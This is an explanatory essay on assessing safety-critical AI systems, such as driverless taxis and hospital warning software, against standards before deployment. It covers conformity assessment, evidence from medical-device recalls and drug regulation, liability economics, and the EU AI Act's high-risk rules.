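# Assessing safety-critical AI systems against standards before deployment

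## What it means to assess an AI system against a standard

A safety-critical AI system is one whose failure can injure or kill people. Examples include driverless cars, diagnostic software, the controllers of some industrial machines, and general-purpose models capable enough to help a user do something dangerous. Pre-deployment assessment means comparing such a system with a published set of requirements before many people depend on it. Aviation regulators have long worked this way. AI systems are harder to assess because much of their behaviour comes from training on data, so an assessor cannot determine it by reading the code.

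### Two examples

A driverless taxi service carries passengers through a city. Its software takes in camera images and distance measurements, classifies the objects around the car, predicts how they will move, and steers and brakes accordingly. The people most at risk are outside the car, such as a pedestrian the software fails to detect or a cyclist whose turn it predicts wrongly. Passengers also face collisions, hard braking and drop-offs in moving traffic. A car that stops in the wrong place can also delay an ambulance and harm a patient who may never have been near the car.

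The other example is hospital software that flags patients who are deteriorating. It takes heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and laboratory results from the patient's record, computes a risk score, and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score passes a set level. The software does not treat patients itself, so any harm it causes depends on how staff respond to it. If it misses a patient with a spreading infection, treatment starts late, and even later if nurses check patients less often because they rely on the software. If it raises too many false alarms, staff learn to ignore it, or leave a sicker patient to answer it. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) make the same point in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* about a program that predicts equipment failure, where the prediction has little direct effect and the risk arises from how operators interpret it and how false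 alarms affect their trust.

The harm may also fall more heavily on some groups than on others. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* gives the example of a pilot-health monitor that works better for some ethnic groups than for others. The FAA treats this as a safety matter, and the designer must show that the monitor works for all pilots. Ward software trained mostly on one group of patients could have the same flaw.

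### From law to release

Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines a standard as a document that people settle by consensus and a recognised body approves, and that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use" (entry *standard*, 2013). It defines a regulation as a document of "binding legislative rules" that an authority adopts (entry *regulation*, 2013). ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) explains that under world trade law, standards are voluntary and technical regulations are mandatory. In everyday usage, binding rules are sometimes called standards too, such as the US "Federal motor vehicle safety standards", which a government agency issues.

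Safety laws tend to state general goals. For example, a law might require software that monitors hospital patients to be accurate enough for its purpose, which is too vague to check a product against on its own. A standard makes the goal checkable by specifying details such as which patient records the test must use, what counts as a missed deterioration, and how to report the uncertainty in the result. An assessor then runs the test, or examines the record of it, and compares the result with the requirement. Finally, an authority allows or refuses release.

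Bisconti and Galisai describe the European system in nearly these terms. They explain that without a standard, each provider (the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name) would invent its own proof of adequacy, and assessors would find it hard to compare evidence from different providers. EU law also gives providers a legal advantage for using certain standards. According to the European Commission, a product that complies with a European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal has a "presumption of conformity", and an authority that doubts the product has to prove that it does not conform.

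The assessor's part of the work is called conformity assessment. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, defines it as demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements, and adds that the result can be negative. A "specified requirement" is a need or expectation that someone has stated. The assessment therefore does not cover a hazard that nobody wrote into the requirements, and a system can meet every requirement and still be dangerous.

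An assessor has several ways of working, and ISO/IEC separate them:

- Testing determines a characteristic by a set procedure, as when an assessor runs the ward software on stored patient records and counts the misses.
- Inspection means examining the object itself and can rest on professional judgement. An engineer who looks over the taxi's sensor mountings is inspecting.
- An audit gathers information and evaluates it against requirements fixed beforehand. Its object is often an organisation's procedures, such as the way a taxi company handles fault reports.

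The terms also depend on who does the assessment. ISO/IEC call it first-party assessment when the provider assesses its own product, even if the provider hires an outside consultant and controls the work. A second party has an interest in the product as a user, such as a purchaser who checks the goods. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. A provider's own statement that its product conforms is called a declaration. Certification, in the strict sense, is such a statement by a third party.

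The European Union and the United States differ in who certifies that a car meets the rules. European Union vehicle law (2024) defines type approval as a procedure in which an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component satisfies the rules. In the United States, the *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025) from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, explains that the agency does not certify vehicles. The manufacturer certifies its own product and must use "reasonable care" in doing so. In ISO/IEC's terms, this self-certification is only a declaration. In a letter about window glass, NHTSA contrasted its practice with the European one, in which a manufacturer must deliver an item to specified institutes for testing before selling it. NHTSA still tests products and enforces the rules, but manufacturers do not need its approval before they sell a vehicle.

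An AI system can undergo a legally required assessment without an independent assessor. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, examined the procedures in the EU's general law on AI. They found that providers of high-risk systems in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement follow an internal procedure with no outside body involved, and that none of the Act's assessment procedures currently applies to AI in vehicles. A company that reports its system "passed a conformity assessment" may have done the assessment itself, so the first thing to check is who carried it out.

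### Process standards and outcome standards

A process standard sets out how an organisation must build and manage a system. One example is the quality-management standard that the European Commission has requested for AI providers, which also covers how they monitor products after sale. An assessor checks compliance mainly by auditing whether the procedures exist and whether people follow them.

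An outcome standard sets out what a product must achieve, regardless of how it is made. The US vehicle safety standards are outcome standards, and NHTSA (2020) describes them as setting a minimum performance threshold that a vehicle or item of equipment must meet. An assessor can check a windscreen against its threshold without knowing anything about the factory that made it.

A provider can follow every required procedure and still produce ward software that misses too many patients. Assessors could detect this failure with an outcome standard, but only if experts can agree on a maximum miss rate and a test that measures it. That maximum has to be set for the field of use because, as Bisconti and Galisai observe, a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis.

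### Why learned software resists inspection

Conventional safety software starts from written requirements. Suppose an aircraft must sound a warning when it descends below a certain height with its wheels up. Engineers turn that into a requirement on the warning system, then into a more detailed one on the software, and then into a few lines of code. A reviewer can trace the requirement to the code and confirm that the code meets it. The reviewer can also trace each line of code back to a requirement, which exposes code that serves no stated purpose. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, depends on this two-way tracing.

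A neural network has no such path. It consists of layers of simple arithmetic, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs at each step. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. No particular weight stands for "pedestrian" or "wheels up". The FAA concludes that when a component is learned, the links between levels of requirements "are broken", meaning that the designer cannot derive requirements that describe the network directly, or show that they together meet the requirement above them. The weights are "often inscrutable to human review".

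Sources disagree about the cause of the problem. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a comparison of aviation certification with AI governance, attributes much of it to a lack of determinism. DO-178C assumes that the same input always produces the same output, and the paper argues that a trained network does not satisfy this assumption. Non-determinism seems not to be the root of the problem, though many AI systems in use are non-deterministic. The FAA classes a network whose weights no longer change as a fixed, deterministic algorithm, and still finds the links broken. Bisconti and Galisai note that engineers can make outputs repeatable by fixing the random seeds and controlling the hardware and software versions, though such a set-up often fails to match real operating conditions. Repeatability lets an assessor reproduce a test result, but it does not explain why the network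 gave that result or show what it would do with the next input.

The main concern is how the system will behave on inputs it has not yet seen. In hand-written code, a visible condition marks where behaviour changes, so a tester can target it. In a neural network, the output for a new input depends on how the trained function behaves between and beyond its training examples. The function can be wrong on an input that looks ordinary to a person, such as a pedestrian in a pale coat against a pale wall, or a patient whose heart rate stays steady only because of a drug that slows the heart. Safety engineers normally list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences, but the FAA warns that with a learned component the anomalous behaviour "may not be identified, or even identifiable".

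An AI system's dependence on data also makes it harder to assess. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, told a conference of aviation authorities that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it, so an assessor has to examine the data as well as the product. Because of this dependence, performance can also decay while the software stays the same. If a hospital changes its laboratory equipment or begins to admit a different mix of patients, the ward software may start to miss cases without any visible fault. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how companies run such systems, points out that the usual operational measures, such as processor and memory use, remain normal when this happens.

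An assessor also cannot approve a learned component once and rely on that approval wherever the component is used. Developers of driverless cars often take a general-purpose network and fine-tune it, which means training it further for a specific task. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) explains that fine-tuning changes the weights and so makes any earlier proof or validation obsolete.

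Mathematical proof is possible for some small networks. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that Katz and colleagues formally verified exact safety properties of a network for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The paper puts the practical limit of such methods at a few thousand neurons. They also need full access to the weights, which sellers of commercial models rarely give. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a cruder method that divides the range of each input into steps, then checks the network against a formal specification for every valid combination.

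Whether every combination of inputs can be checked depends on the number of inputs. Five inputs with 100 steps each make ten billion combinations, which a computer can work through. A greyscale image of only 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades, has about $10^{1888}$ possible values, so checking every input from the taxi's cameras is far from feasible. Ward software with a handful of inputs might be small enough, but the check also needs a specification of the right answer for every combination. If doctors could write that specification, the hospital would have little need for a learned model.

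US aircraft regulations already require any system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard, and the FAA expects those rules to remain adequate for learned software. The problem is in the supporting standards whose accepted methods assume that people can read the design. Evidence about a learned system has to come mostly from tests, statistics and a structured argument, called a safety case, that ties them to a claim of safety.

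The evidence must also apply to a particular version of the system. The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed in use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing during operation. Each update to a learned system needs its own safety assurance. Nobody can qualify every version of a learning system, and the FAA still regards this problem as a research topic.

### Degrees of deployment

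"Deployment" covers a wide range of situations. A self-driving taxi company may start by testing its cars on a closed track, move to public roads with a safety driver, then carry passengers in one district, and eventually run thousands of cars in many cities. A hospital can run ward software on old records, then on live patients with the alerts hidden from staff, then with the alerts visible on one ward. The provider may then sell the software to hundreds of hospitals.

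Regulators already treat such steps differently. European Union vehicle law lets a manufacturer seek approval for individual prototypes that it runs on the road in a specific test programme. The FAA expects the highest level of safety from scheduled passenger flights and accepts a lower level from experimental aircraft and small drones. It wants to gain experience with AI in those lower-risk categories first.

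A fault can injure far more people in a full fleet than in a trial. If a fault in the taxi software causes one serious injury every ten million kilometres, twenty trial cars that each cover 50,000 kilometres a year would cause one such injury in ten years, on average. Twenty thousand cars would cause a hundred a year, because they all run the same weights and so all have the fault. A rule that requires assessment "before deployment" therefore has to specify which step counts as deployment. In the AI Act, that step is placing a high-risk system on the market or putting it into service, as Jacobs and colleagues explain.

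## Whether to require assessment before deployment

A legal requirement for assessment holds back safe systems as well as dangerous ones, and providers pay for it either way. The argument for accepting that cost has five premises:

1. Death and serious injury cannot be undone, and a defect in an AI system is present in every copy.
2. The people at risk, such as patients and pedestrians, can neither judge the system nor refuse the risk.
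3. The threat of lawsuits after an accident deters providers too little.
4. Assessment catches enough dangerous defects to be worth its cost.
5. A common standard does this better than an assessor's judgement in each case.

Someone can accept that the harm is permanent, that the victims have no choice and that lawsuits deter too little, and still oppose requiring assessment because they think it finds few defects or takes too long. Most of the available evidence is about how many defects assessment finds and how long it takes.

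### Permanent harm, copied into every unit

A driverless taxi company that finds a software fault after a fatal crash can compensate the family but cannot undo the death. By then every car in the fleet has been driving with the fault, whereas a bad human driver endangers only the people around one car. Medical software spreads faults in the same way. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) traced recalls of devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared for sale. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 recalls, which covered about 935,000 units.

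Opponents can answer that repairs can be copied too. Once engineers know why the software misjudged a cyclist, they can correct the whole fleet overnight, which nobody can do with human drivers. But engineers can't repair a fault until someone notices it, and when a system misses a hospital patient's deterioration, the result looks much like the ordinary course of an illness. Recalls can also take years. Of the 182 that Lee and colleagues counted, 108 were still open when the study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

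A harder objection to answer is that withholding a system can also do permanent harm. Patients can die because a ward has no warning software, as well as because the software misses them. Since the harm can be permanent either way, whether to require assessment depends on how many deaths it prevents and how many it causes through delay.

### Risks that people cannot judge or refuse

Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, explains why patients cannot protect themselves in an unregulated drug market. The patient leaves the choice to a doctor, who neither takes the drug nor pays for it. The doctor relies heavily on the manufacturer for information, and the manufacturer has little reason to make that information complete. In Latin America, where regulation was looser, manufacturers made broader claims for their drugs and disclosed fewer hazards than in the United States. Patients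 are in the same position with ward software, because the hospital chooses it, the provider supplies most of the evidence, and the patient bears the risk.

Professional buyers do learn, however. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) looked at 16 new drugs that medical experts had rated as ineffective or as no better than cheaper ones. Their market shares fell by about 13% a year between the first and fourth years on sale. Doctors can only learn this way from patients who have already taken the drug, which may be tolerable if a bad drug only wastes money, but not if it kills people.

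A pedestrian is in a weaker position than a patient, because pedestrians buy nothing and have no doctor choosing for them. They can refuse the risk from a driverless taxi only by staying off the street. Pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, but states test those drivers before letting them drive alone. The comparison therefore supports some assessment of driverless taxis, though perhaps one that is easy to pass.

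### How far the comparison with vaccines holds

*Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Heppner, 2023) compares AI systems with vaccines. It points out that even at the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, people would have thought it grossly irresponsible to test a vaccine's safety during or after its general release. Yet companies routinely test driving software among people who do not know they are part of a test.

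The main example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck in Arizona in 2018. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking system to test its own software, which detected Herzberg but failed to classify her as a pedestrian, and the car did not brake. The safety driver was distracted. The chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, thought the Volvo system might have prevented the death.

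Millar and Heppner take three principles from medical research. Companies should obtain informed consent from the people they expose to a test. They should keep existing safeguards in place, as a medical trial must give its subjects the best proven treatment. They should also report harmful events, possibly with an agreed level of harm at which testing stops. Millar and Heppner say they are not calling for randomised trials or onerous testing before release. Their argument therefore supports the claim that bystanders deserve protection, but it doesn't show that assessment before deployment is the right way to protect them.

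The principle about safeguards applies well here. An assessor can check that a test car's factory braking still works, or that nurses keep up their usual observations while a hospital tries out ward software. Consent is harder to apply. Millar and Heppner want test subjects to have a meaningful chance to opt out, which a hospital could offer its patients and a carmaker its customers, but nobody could have offered it to Herzberg. If the people at risk cannot decide for themselves, a public authority has to decide for them, which is a reason for outside assessment. However, medical ethics normally treats the subject's own consent as essential.

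A vaccine keeps its formula after approval, but a taxi company may change its driving software every few weeks. A vaccine trial can compare infections in two groups within months, whereas fatal crashes are so rare that a trial fleet would need a very long time to show a difference. A hospital can test ward software more like a vaccine, by identifying the patients, assigning some of them to the software and comparing the results.

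The pandemic also provides evidence that waiting for approval can do harm. *Peltzman Revisited*, a reassessment of FDA regulation, concludes that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". Regulators still required trials, so this supports faster assessment rather than skipping it.

### Whether lawsuits deter enough

A government could let companies release systems without prior approval and make them pay for any harm. US vehicle law partly follows this approach, since manufacturers certify their own cars. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: whether private parties or the regulator know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the full harm, how likely that party is to escape a lawsuit, and how much each system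 costs to run.

A simple calculation shows how limited assets and missing lawsuits weaken deterrence. Suppose a precaution costs $c$ and lowers the probability of an accident by $\Delta p$, and the accident would cause harm $h$. The precaution is worth taking for society if

$$c < \Delta p \times h$$

A company with assets $A$ cannot pay more than it owns. If the chance that victims sue successfully is $q$, the company gains from the precaution only if

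$$c < \Delta p \times q \times \min(h, A)$$

where $\min(h, A)$ is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Take a start-up with assets of \$50 million whose software might cause \$400 million of harm. Extra testing would cost \$2 million and cut the probability of the accident by one percentage point. The testing saves society an expected \$4 million. It saves the start-up \$500,000 if a successful lawsuit is certain, and \$250,000 if the chance is one half. A company that considers only its own costs will skip the test.

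The case for regulation is stronger for ward software than for taxis. A taxi crash happens in public, the car's sensors record it, and the victim knows whom to sue. An operator that belongs to a large corporation can probably pay damages, so liability should deter it fairly well. Liability should deter a small competitor much less, because it may be unable to pay. With ward software, the family of a patient who died may never learn that an alert should have sounded. A lawsuit is therefore unlikely, however rich the provider is.

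Compulsory insurance is the natural alternative to required assessment for small companies, since the insurer pays when the company cannot. An insurer that wants to price the policy correctly has to assess the system, so insurance may lead to private assessment instead of public assessment. Insurance does not address harm that nobody traces to its source.

Shavell's other two conditions give some support to liability. A provider usually knows its own system better than an official does, so the official may demand useless precautions. This advantage is smaller for learned software, because the provider cannot predict all of the system's behaviour either, and a regulator that collects accident reports from many companies may know more about rare hazards. Liability also looks cheaper to run, because courts deal only with cases in which someone claims harm, while assessors must examine every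 product.

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell shows that using both liability and regulation is generally better for society than using either alone. Regulation falls short because the regulator lacks perfect information, and liability falls short because some parties escape lawsuits or cannot pay. On this reasoning, a provider whose system has passed an assessment should remain liable for harm the system causes.

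### What assessment catches: evidence from medical devices

Some of the best data on assessed AI systems comes from AI-enabled medical devices. The FDA clears nearly all of them through its 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require a prospective study, which would enrol patients and follow what happens to them.

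Lee and colleagues matched 950 cleared devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They used the FDA's public summaries to sort the devices into those with no reported clinical validation, those validated on existing data and those tested in a prospective trial. Sixty devices (6.3%) had at least one recall. Recalled devices with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls, compared with 1.9 for those validated on existing data and 2.0 for those tested in a prospective trial. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) after adjustment for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty.

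The study also reports that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. That figure probably overstates the long-run share of early recalls, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late one. But the study's survival estimates, which allow for short follow-up, also show an early peak. They put the share of devices without any recall at 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five, so first recalls fell from about 3.4% of devices in the first year to about 1.6% a year in the next two and less than 1% a year after that. Better testing before release might have found the faults that surfaced so early.

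A follow-up found a weaker link with validation. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, of which 43 had been recalled. The simple comparison looks striking:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
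| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The gap shrank considerably when Ren and colleagues accounted for other features of the devices. Devices with missing information had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52), so the data are compatible with no difference. For a typical radiology device, the estimated one-year recall risk was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, again with wide intervals. Whether a product included hardware mattered far more. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device and 2.1% of those that were software alone.

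The two teams used overlapping sets of devices and stopped counting about three months apart, yet they disagree on how many devices were recalled. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm Lee and colleagues' figures. Another 2026 paper, *PROACTIVE-AI*, trained a program to predict recalls and found that the number of patients in clinical trials was the most influential variable, but it used Lee and colleagues' dataset, so it adds little independent support.

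Even a clear association between trials and fewer recalls would not show that trials prevent recalls, because companies that pay for trials may also engineer their products more carefully. Recalls also depend on use, since a fault in a widely used device is more likely to be found. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices that Lee and colleagues studied but accounted for 92% of the recalls, which may partly reflect how widely hospitals use their products. Manufacturers may also recall a device for a fault that hurt no one.

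A more basic problem with using recalls to judge assessment is that they show only what review missed, since every device in both studies had passed FDA review. Recall databases don't include faults that a company corrected because it expected questions from the FDA, or products it dropped because it could not defend them. A low recall rate could mean that review works, that the devices were safe anyway, or that nobody was looking for faults.

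Regulators can occasionally see what review prevented by looking at another country. The FDA kept the sedative thalidomide off the US market while doctors in Europe prescribed it, and European mothers who had taken it gave birth to deformed babies. US rules still let the manufacturer distribute the drug for research with almost no supervision. Seidman reports that about 20,000 US patients received it, including 624 reported as pregnant, and that ten deformed babies were born to women who took it from these supplies early in pregnancy. No such comparison exists yet for AI devices. A regulator could create one by requiring clinical trials for some classes of device a few years before others.

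Critics also warn that assessment can give false reassurance. Healthcare Brew cites a March 2025 review that found AI programs with strong clinical data before release "frequently" perform worse in varied real-world clinics. Ren and colleagues found that the most common type of reported problem among recalled devices concerned how people used them, which a test on stored records would not reveal. If a certificate leads nurses to check patients less often, it could make the ward more dangerous. An authority can reduce this risk by approving a system only for the conditions in which it was tested and requiring the provider to keep monitoring it.

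The device studies modestly support requiring clinical evidence. They don't show how many injuries assessment prevents, so they cannot establish on their own that it is worth its cost.

### What delay cost in drug regulation

The classic estimate of the cost of assessment comes from Peltzman's study of a 1962 change in US drug law. Since 1938, manufacturers had needed to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. The 1962 amendments also required them to prove that it was effective, gave the FDA control over clinical testing, and removed the time limit on its decisions.

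Manufacturers introduced an average of 41.5 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970, counting only new chemical substances. To test whether the 1962 amendments to US drug law caused the drop, Peltzman fitted a model to the years before 1962 that predicted new drugs from the size of the market. It predicted about 41 a year for the later period, so Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

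Peltzman found little evidence that the missing drugs would have been useless. If false claims had been selling useless drugs before 1962, he reasoned, demand for new drugs would have dropped as doctors gained experience with them, but it hardly did. He then estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay. Patients lost \$300–400 million a year in surplus from missing drugs and another \$50 million because weaker competition raised prices. They saved roughly \$100 million on ineffective drugs under pessimistic assumptions, and Peltzman thought less than half of this was realistic. The net loss was comparable to a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases.

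Seidman describes the FDA's reply at Senate hearings in 1973. Its officials pointed out that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962. They argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed steady for 22 years, that any delay came from insisting on decent tests, and that Americans lacked no valuable drug available abroad. They also rejected the attempt to put a price on a child born without limbs, and said that the benefits of regulation outweighed its costs, though they measured neither.

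Some of these replies were weak. Peltzman's model already accounted for the earlier decline, and the FDA's list of important drugs depended on subjective criteria. The claim about drugs abroad did not last. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain drug by drug and concluded that US patients had lost more than they gained from the stricter approach. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drug bureau retracted the agency's earlier statements. Seidman also reports that the FDA commissioner could not find a single congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count, which is a reason to expect regulators to err towards delay.

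Peltzman's study measures what it cost to add proof of effectiveness and tighter control of trials in 1962. It is often taken as evidence against assessment before sale, but manufacturers already had to submit evidence of safety before the 1962 amendments. The 1973 article leaves out drug safety. In a separate analysis, which Seidman notes is highly speculative, Peltzman found no significant safety benefit from the amendments and suggested accepting more risk in return for faster progress. Wardell wanted to keep a regulatory system, but with less weight on a single yes-or-no decision and more on monitoring after release.

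This history supports assessing AI systems only for safety, rather than also requiring providers to prove every claimed benefit. In medicine, however, safety and effectiveness are hard to separate, since hospital monitoring software that fails to detect when a patient is deteriorating is unsafe because it is ineffective.

### What delay could cost on the roads

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research institute, made a similar argument about driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). More than 37,000 people had died on US roads the year before. Kalra and Groves compared a policy of allowing the cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) explains that they ran their model on 500 possible futures, which varied in such things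 as how fast people bought the cars and how fast the cars improved. Two of the futures illustrate the result:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | about 90% better |
| Year in which driverless cars cover 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saved more lives in the short term in most of the futures. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths. This is mainly because cars in the model improve by gathering experience on the road, and each improvement applies to more cars as more are deployed. Waiting did about equally well only if the cars could improve quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

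Nine years later, there is some evidence on that assumption. Consumers could not buy a driverless car in 2020, and companies such as Alphabet's Waymo ran their own taxi fleets instead. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports Waymo's claim that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the same claim as a percentage, which implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026. An IIHS study of about 50 million miles found a smaller difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*,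 objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so 271 million miles is less than a ten-thousandth of one year's traffic. If the figures are approximately right, Waymo achieved a large safety gain with very limited deployment. Kalra and Groves had considered this unlikely, and it makes waiting look less harmful than their model suggested. But Waymo's cars were carrying passengers on public streets during those miles, so the record supports gradual release over holding cars back until they are nearly perfect. The record also covers crashes and injuries, whereas Kalra and Groves forecast deaths.

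The argument from delay is about how safe a car must be, not whether to assess it. Even a rule that admits cars 10% safer than human drivers requires someone to show that a car is 10% safer, and RAND acknowledged that no accepted method for this existed. Kalra warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and put the right threshold between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. A low threshold may require more evidence than a high one, because a 10% difference is harder to detect than a 90% difference.

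### Common standards and case-by-case judgement

Even if assessment is worthwhile, an authority could judge each system on its merits without publishing a standard. The FDA's history shows the benefits and risks of relying on individual judgement. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the agency, blocked thalidomide on the grounds that the manufacturer had not tested it adequately. The law at the time gave Kelsey limited grounds for refusal, and Seidman attributes the result to luck and unusual courage. But according to FDA staff whom Seidman interviewed, a single official who distrusted the drug companies could also block heart drugs, and the agency approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972.

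A common standard makes the result depend less on who reviews the file. Providers know in advance what evidence they need, and purchasers can compare products. But a fixed standard can omit a hazard or go out of date as the technology changes. Large companies can also afford to send experts to help write the standard, and may favour requirements that suit their own products.

Small companies also object that they must spread the cost of assessment, much of which is fixed, over fewer sales. If an assessment costs \$2 million, a provider that sells ward software to 500 hospitals must recover \$4,000 from each, while one with ten customers must recover \$200,000 from each. The paperwork can also grow. According to Seidman, the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938, 430 for another in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. The EU's AI Act has drawn similar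 complaints. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems, and that the EU's 2026 amendments mostly postponed the problem. The amendments moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and the one for AI safety components in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

Exempting small companies would be a poor remedy. On Shavell's analysis, lawsuits deter companies with few assets the least, and patients are no safer when the provider is small. It would be better to lower the fixed cost of assessment, for example with shared test data and published templates, and to limit the requirements to those relevant to safety. A standard also helps because a small company will spend less following a published method than negotiating its evidence with each assessor. Assessors still need the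 power to ask for more evidence, as Kelsey did, when they see a hazard that the standard omits. They also need a deadline for approving the system or giving reasons for refusing it.

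## Deciding which systems must be assessed

A legislature that requires assessment has to define which systems need it. If the definition is too wide, providers of harmless systems pay for unnecessary assessments, and assessors have less time for dangerous systems. If it is too narrow, some dangerous systems reach the public unchecked.

### Five tests a law could use

A law can sort systems by the type of product, the purpose the provider intends, the severity of the worst failure, the degree of autonomy, or the number of people exposed. Each test makes mistakes in both directions:

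| Test | Wrongly includes | Wrongly leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Type of product | A music recommender in a connected toy, if the law lists toys | A chatbot that gives medical advice, if the law lists only physical products |
| Intended purpose | A wear sensor sold as a safety feature on a machine that already stops safely when the part fails | Software that saves gas in a household appliance but can cause carbon monoxide when it fails |
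| Severity of the worst failure | A heating scheduler, since a long enough chain of mishaps can end in a death | Software that causes a great many minor injuries |
| Autonomy | A robot vacuum cleaner | Ward alert software, because a nurse makes the decision |
| Number of people exposed | A popular photo-sorting app | A safety stop on a press with one operator |

The toy and gas appliance examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a non-binding text published for consultation in May.

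Product type is the easiest test to apply, because a manufacturer always knows what type of product it makes, such as a lift. But this test doesn't take into account what the AI does in the product. Intended purpose comes closer to describing that, and providers can tell before they build a system whether it must be assessed. However, the provider writes the description of the purpose, and saves money if it leaves safety out.

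The severity of potential harm is the most relevant test, since assessment is meant to prevent serious harm. Applying it requires engineering work to establish how the system can fail and what would follow, which is hard for a learned component. The test also needs a minimum likelihood of harm, or almost any product would require assessment.

A system's autonomy affects how much chance a person has to catch its errors, but that is only part of the danger. Hospital software that only alerts nurses takes no action itself, yet a patient can die if it fails to send an alert. The number of people exposed also affects the total harm, as when every car in a taxi fleet has the same fault. But nobody knows that number before release, and a rule that applied only above 10,000 users would take effect after the first 10,000 had already been exposed. The number is more useful for deciding how much evidence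 to require at each stage of a release than for deciding which systems to assess.

A law can also combine tests. If it requires assessment of systems that meet any one of the tests, it covers more dangerous systems but also more harmless ones. If it requires assessment only of systems that meet all of them, it exempts more harmless systems, but also any dangerous system that doesn't meet one of the tests.

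### The EU rule

Article 6(1) of the AI Act uses both kinds of combination. A system is high-risk, and therefore needs a conformity assessment, if

$$(P \lor S \lor F) \land T$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and", and the letters stand for these statements:

- $P$: the AI system is itself a product covered by one of the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as those on toys, lifts, medical devices and vehicles.
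- $S$: the system is a component of such a product, and its purpose is to protect health, safety or property.
- $F$: the system is a component of such a product, and its failure would endanger people or property.
- $T$: the product must undergo third-party conformity assessment before sale.

Under Article 3(14) of the EU AI Act, a component is a "safety component" if it performs a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. Article 6(2) provides a separate route to high-risk classification for uses listed in Annex III. Most of these, such as recruitment and education, mainly concern people's rights, but the list also includes emergency patient triage.

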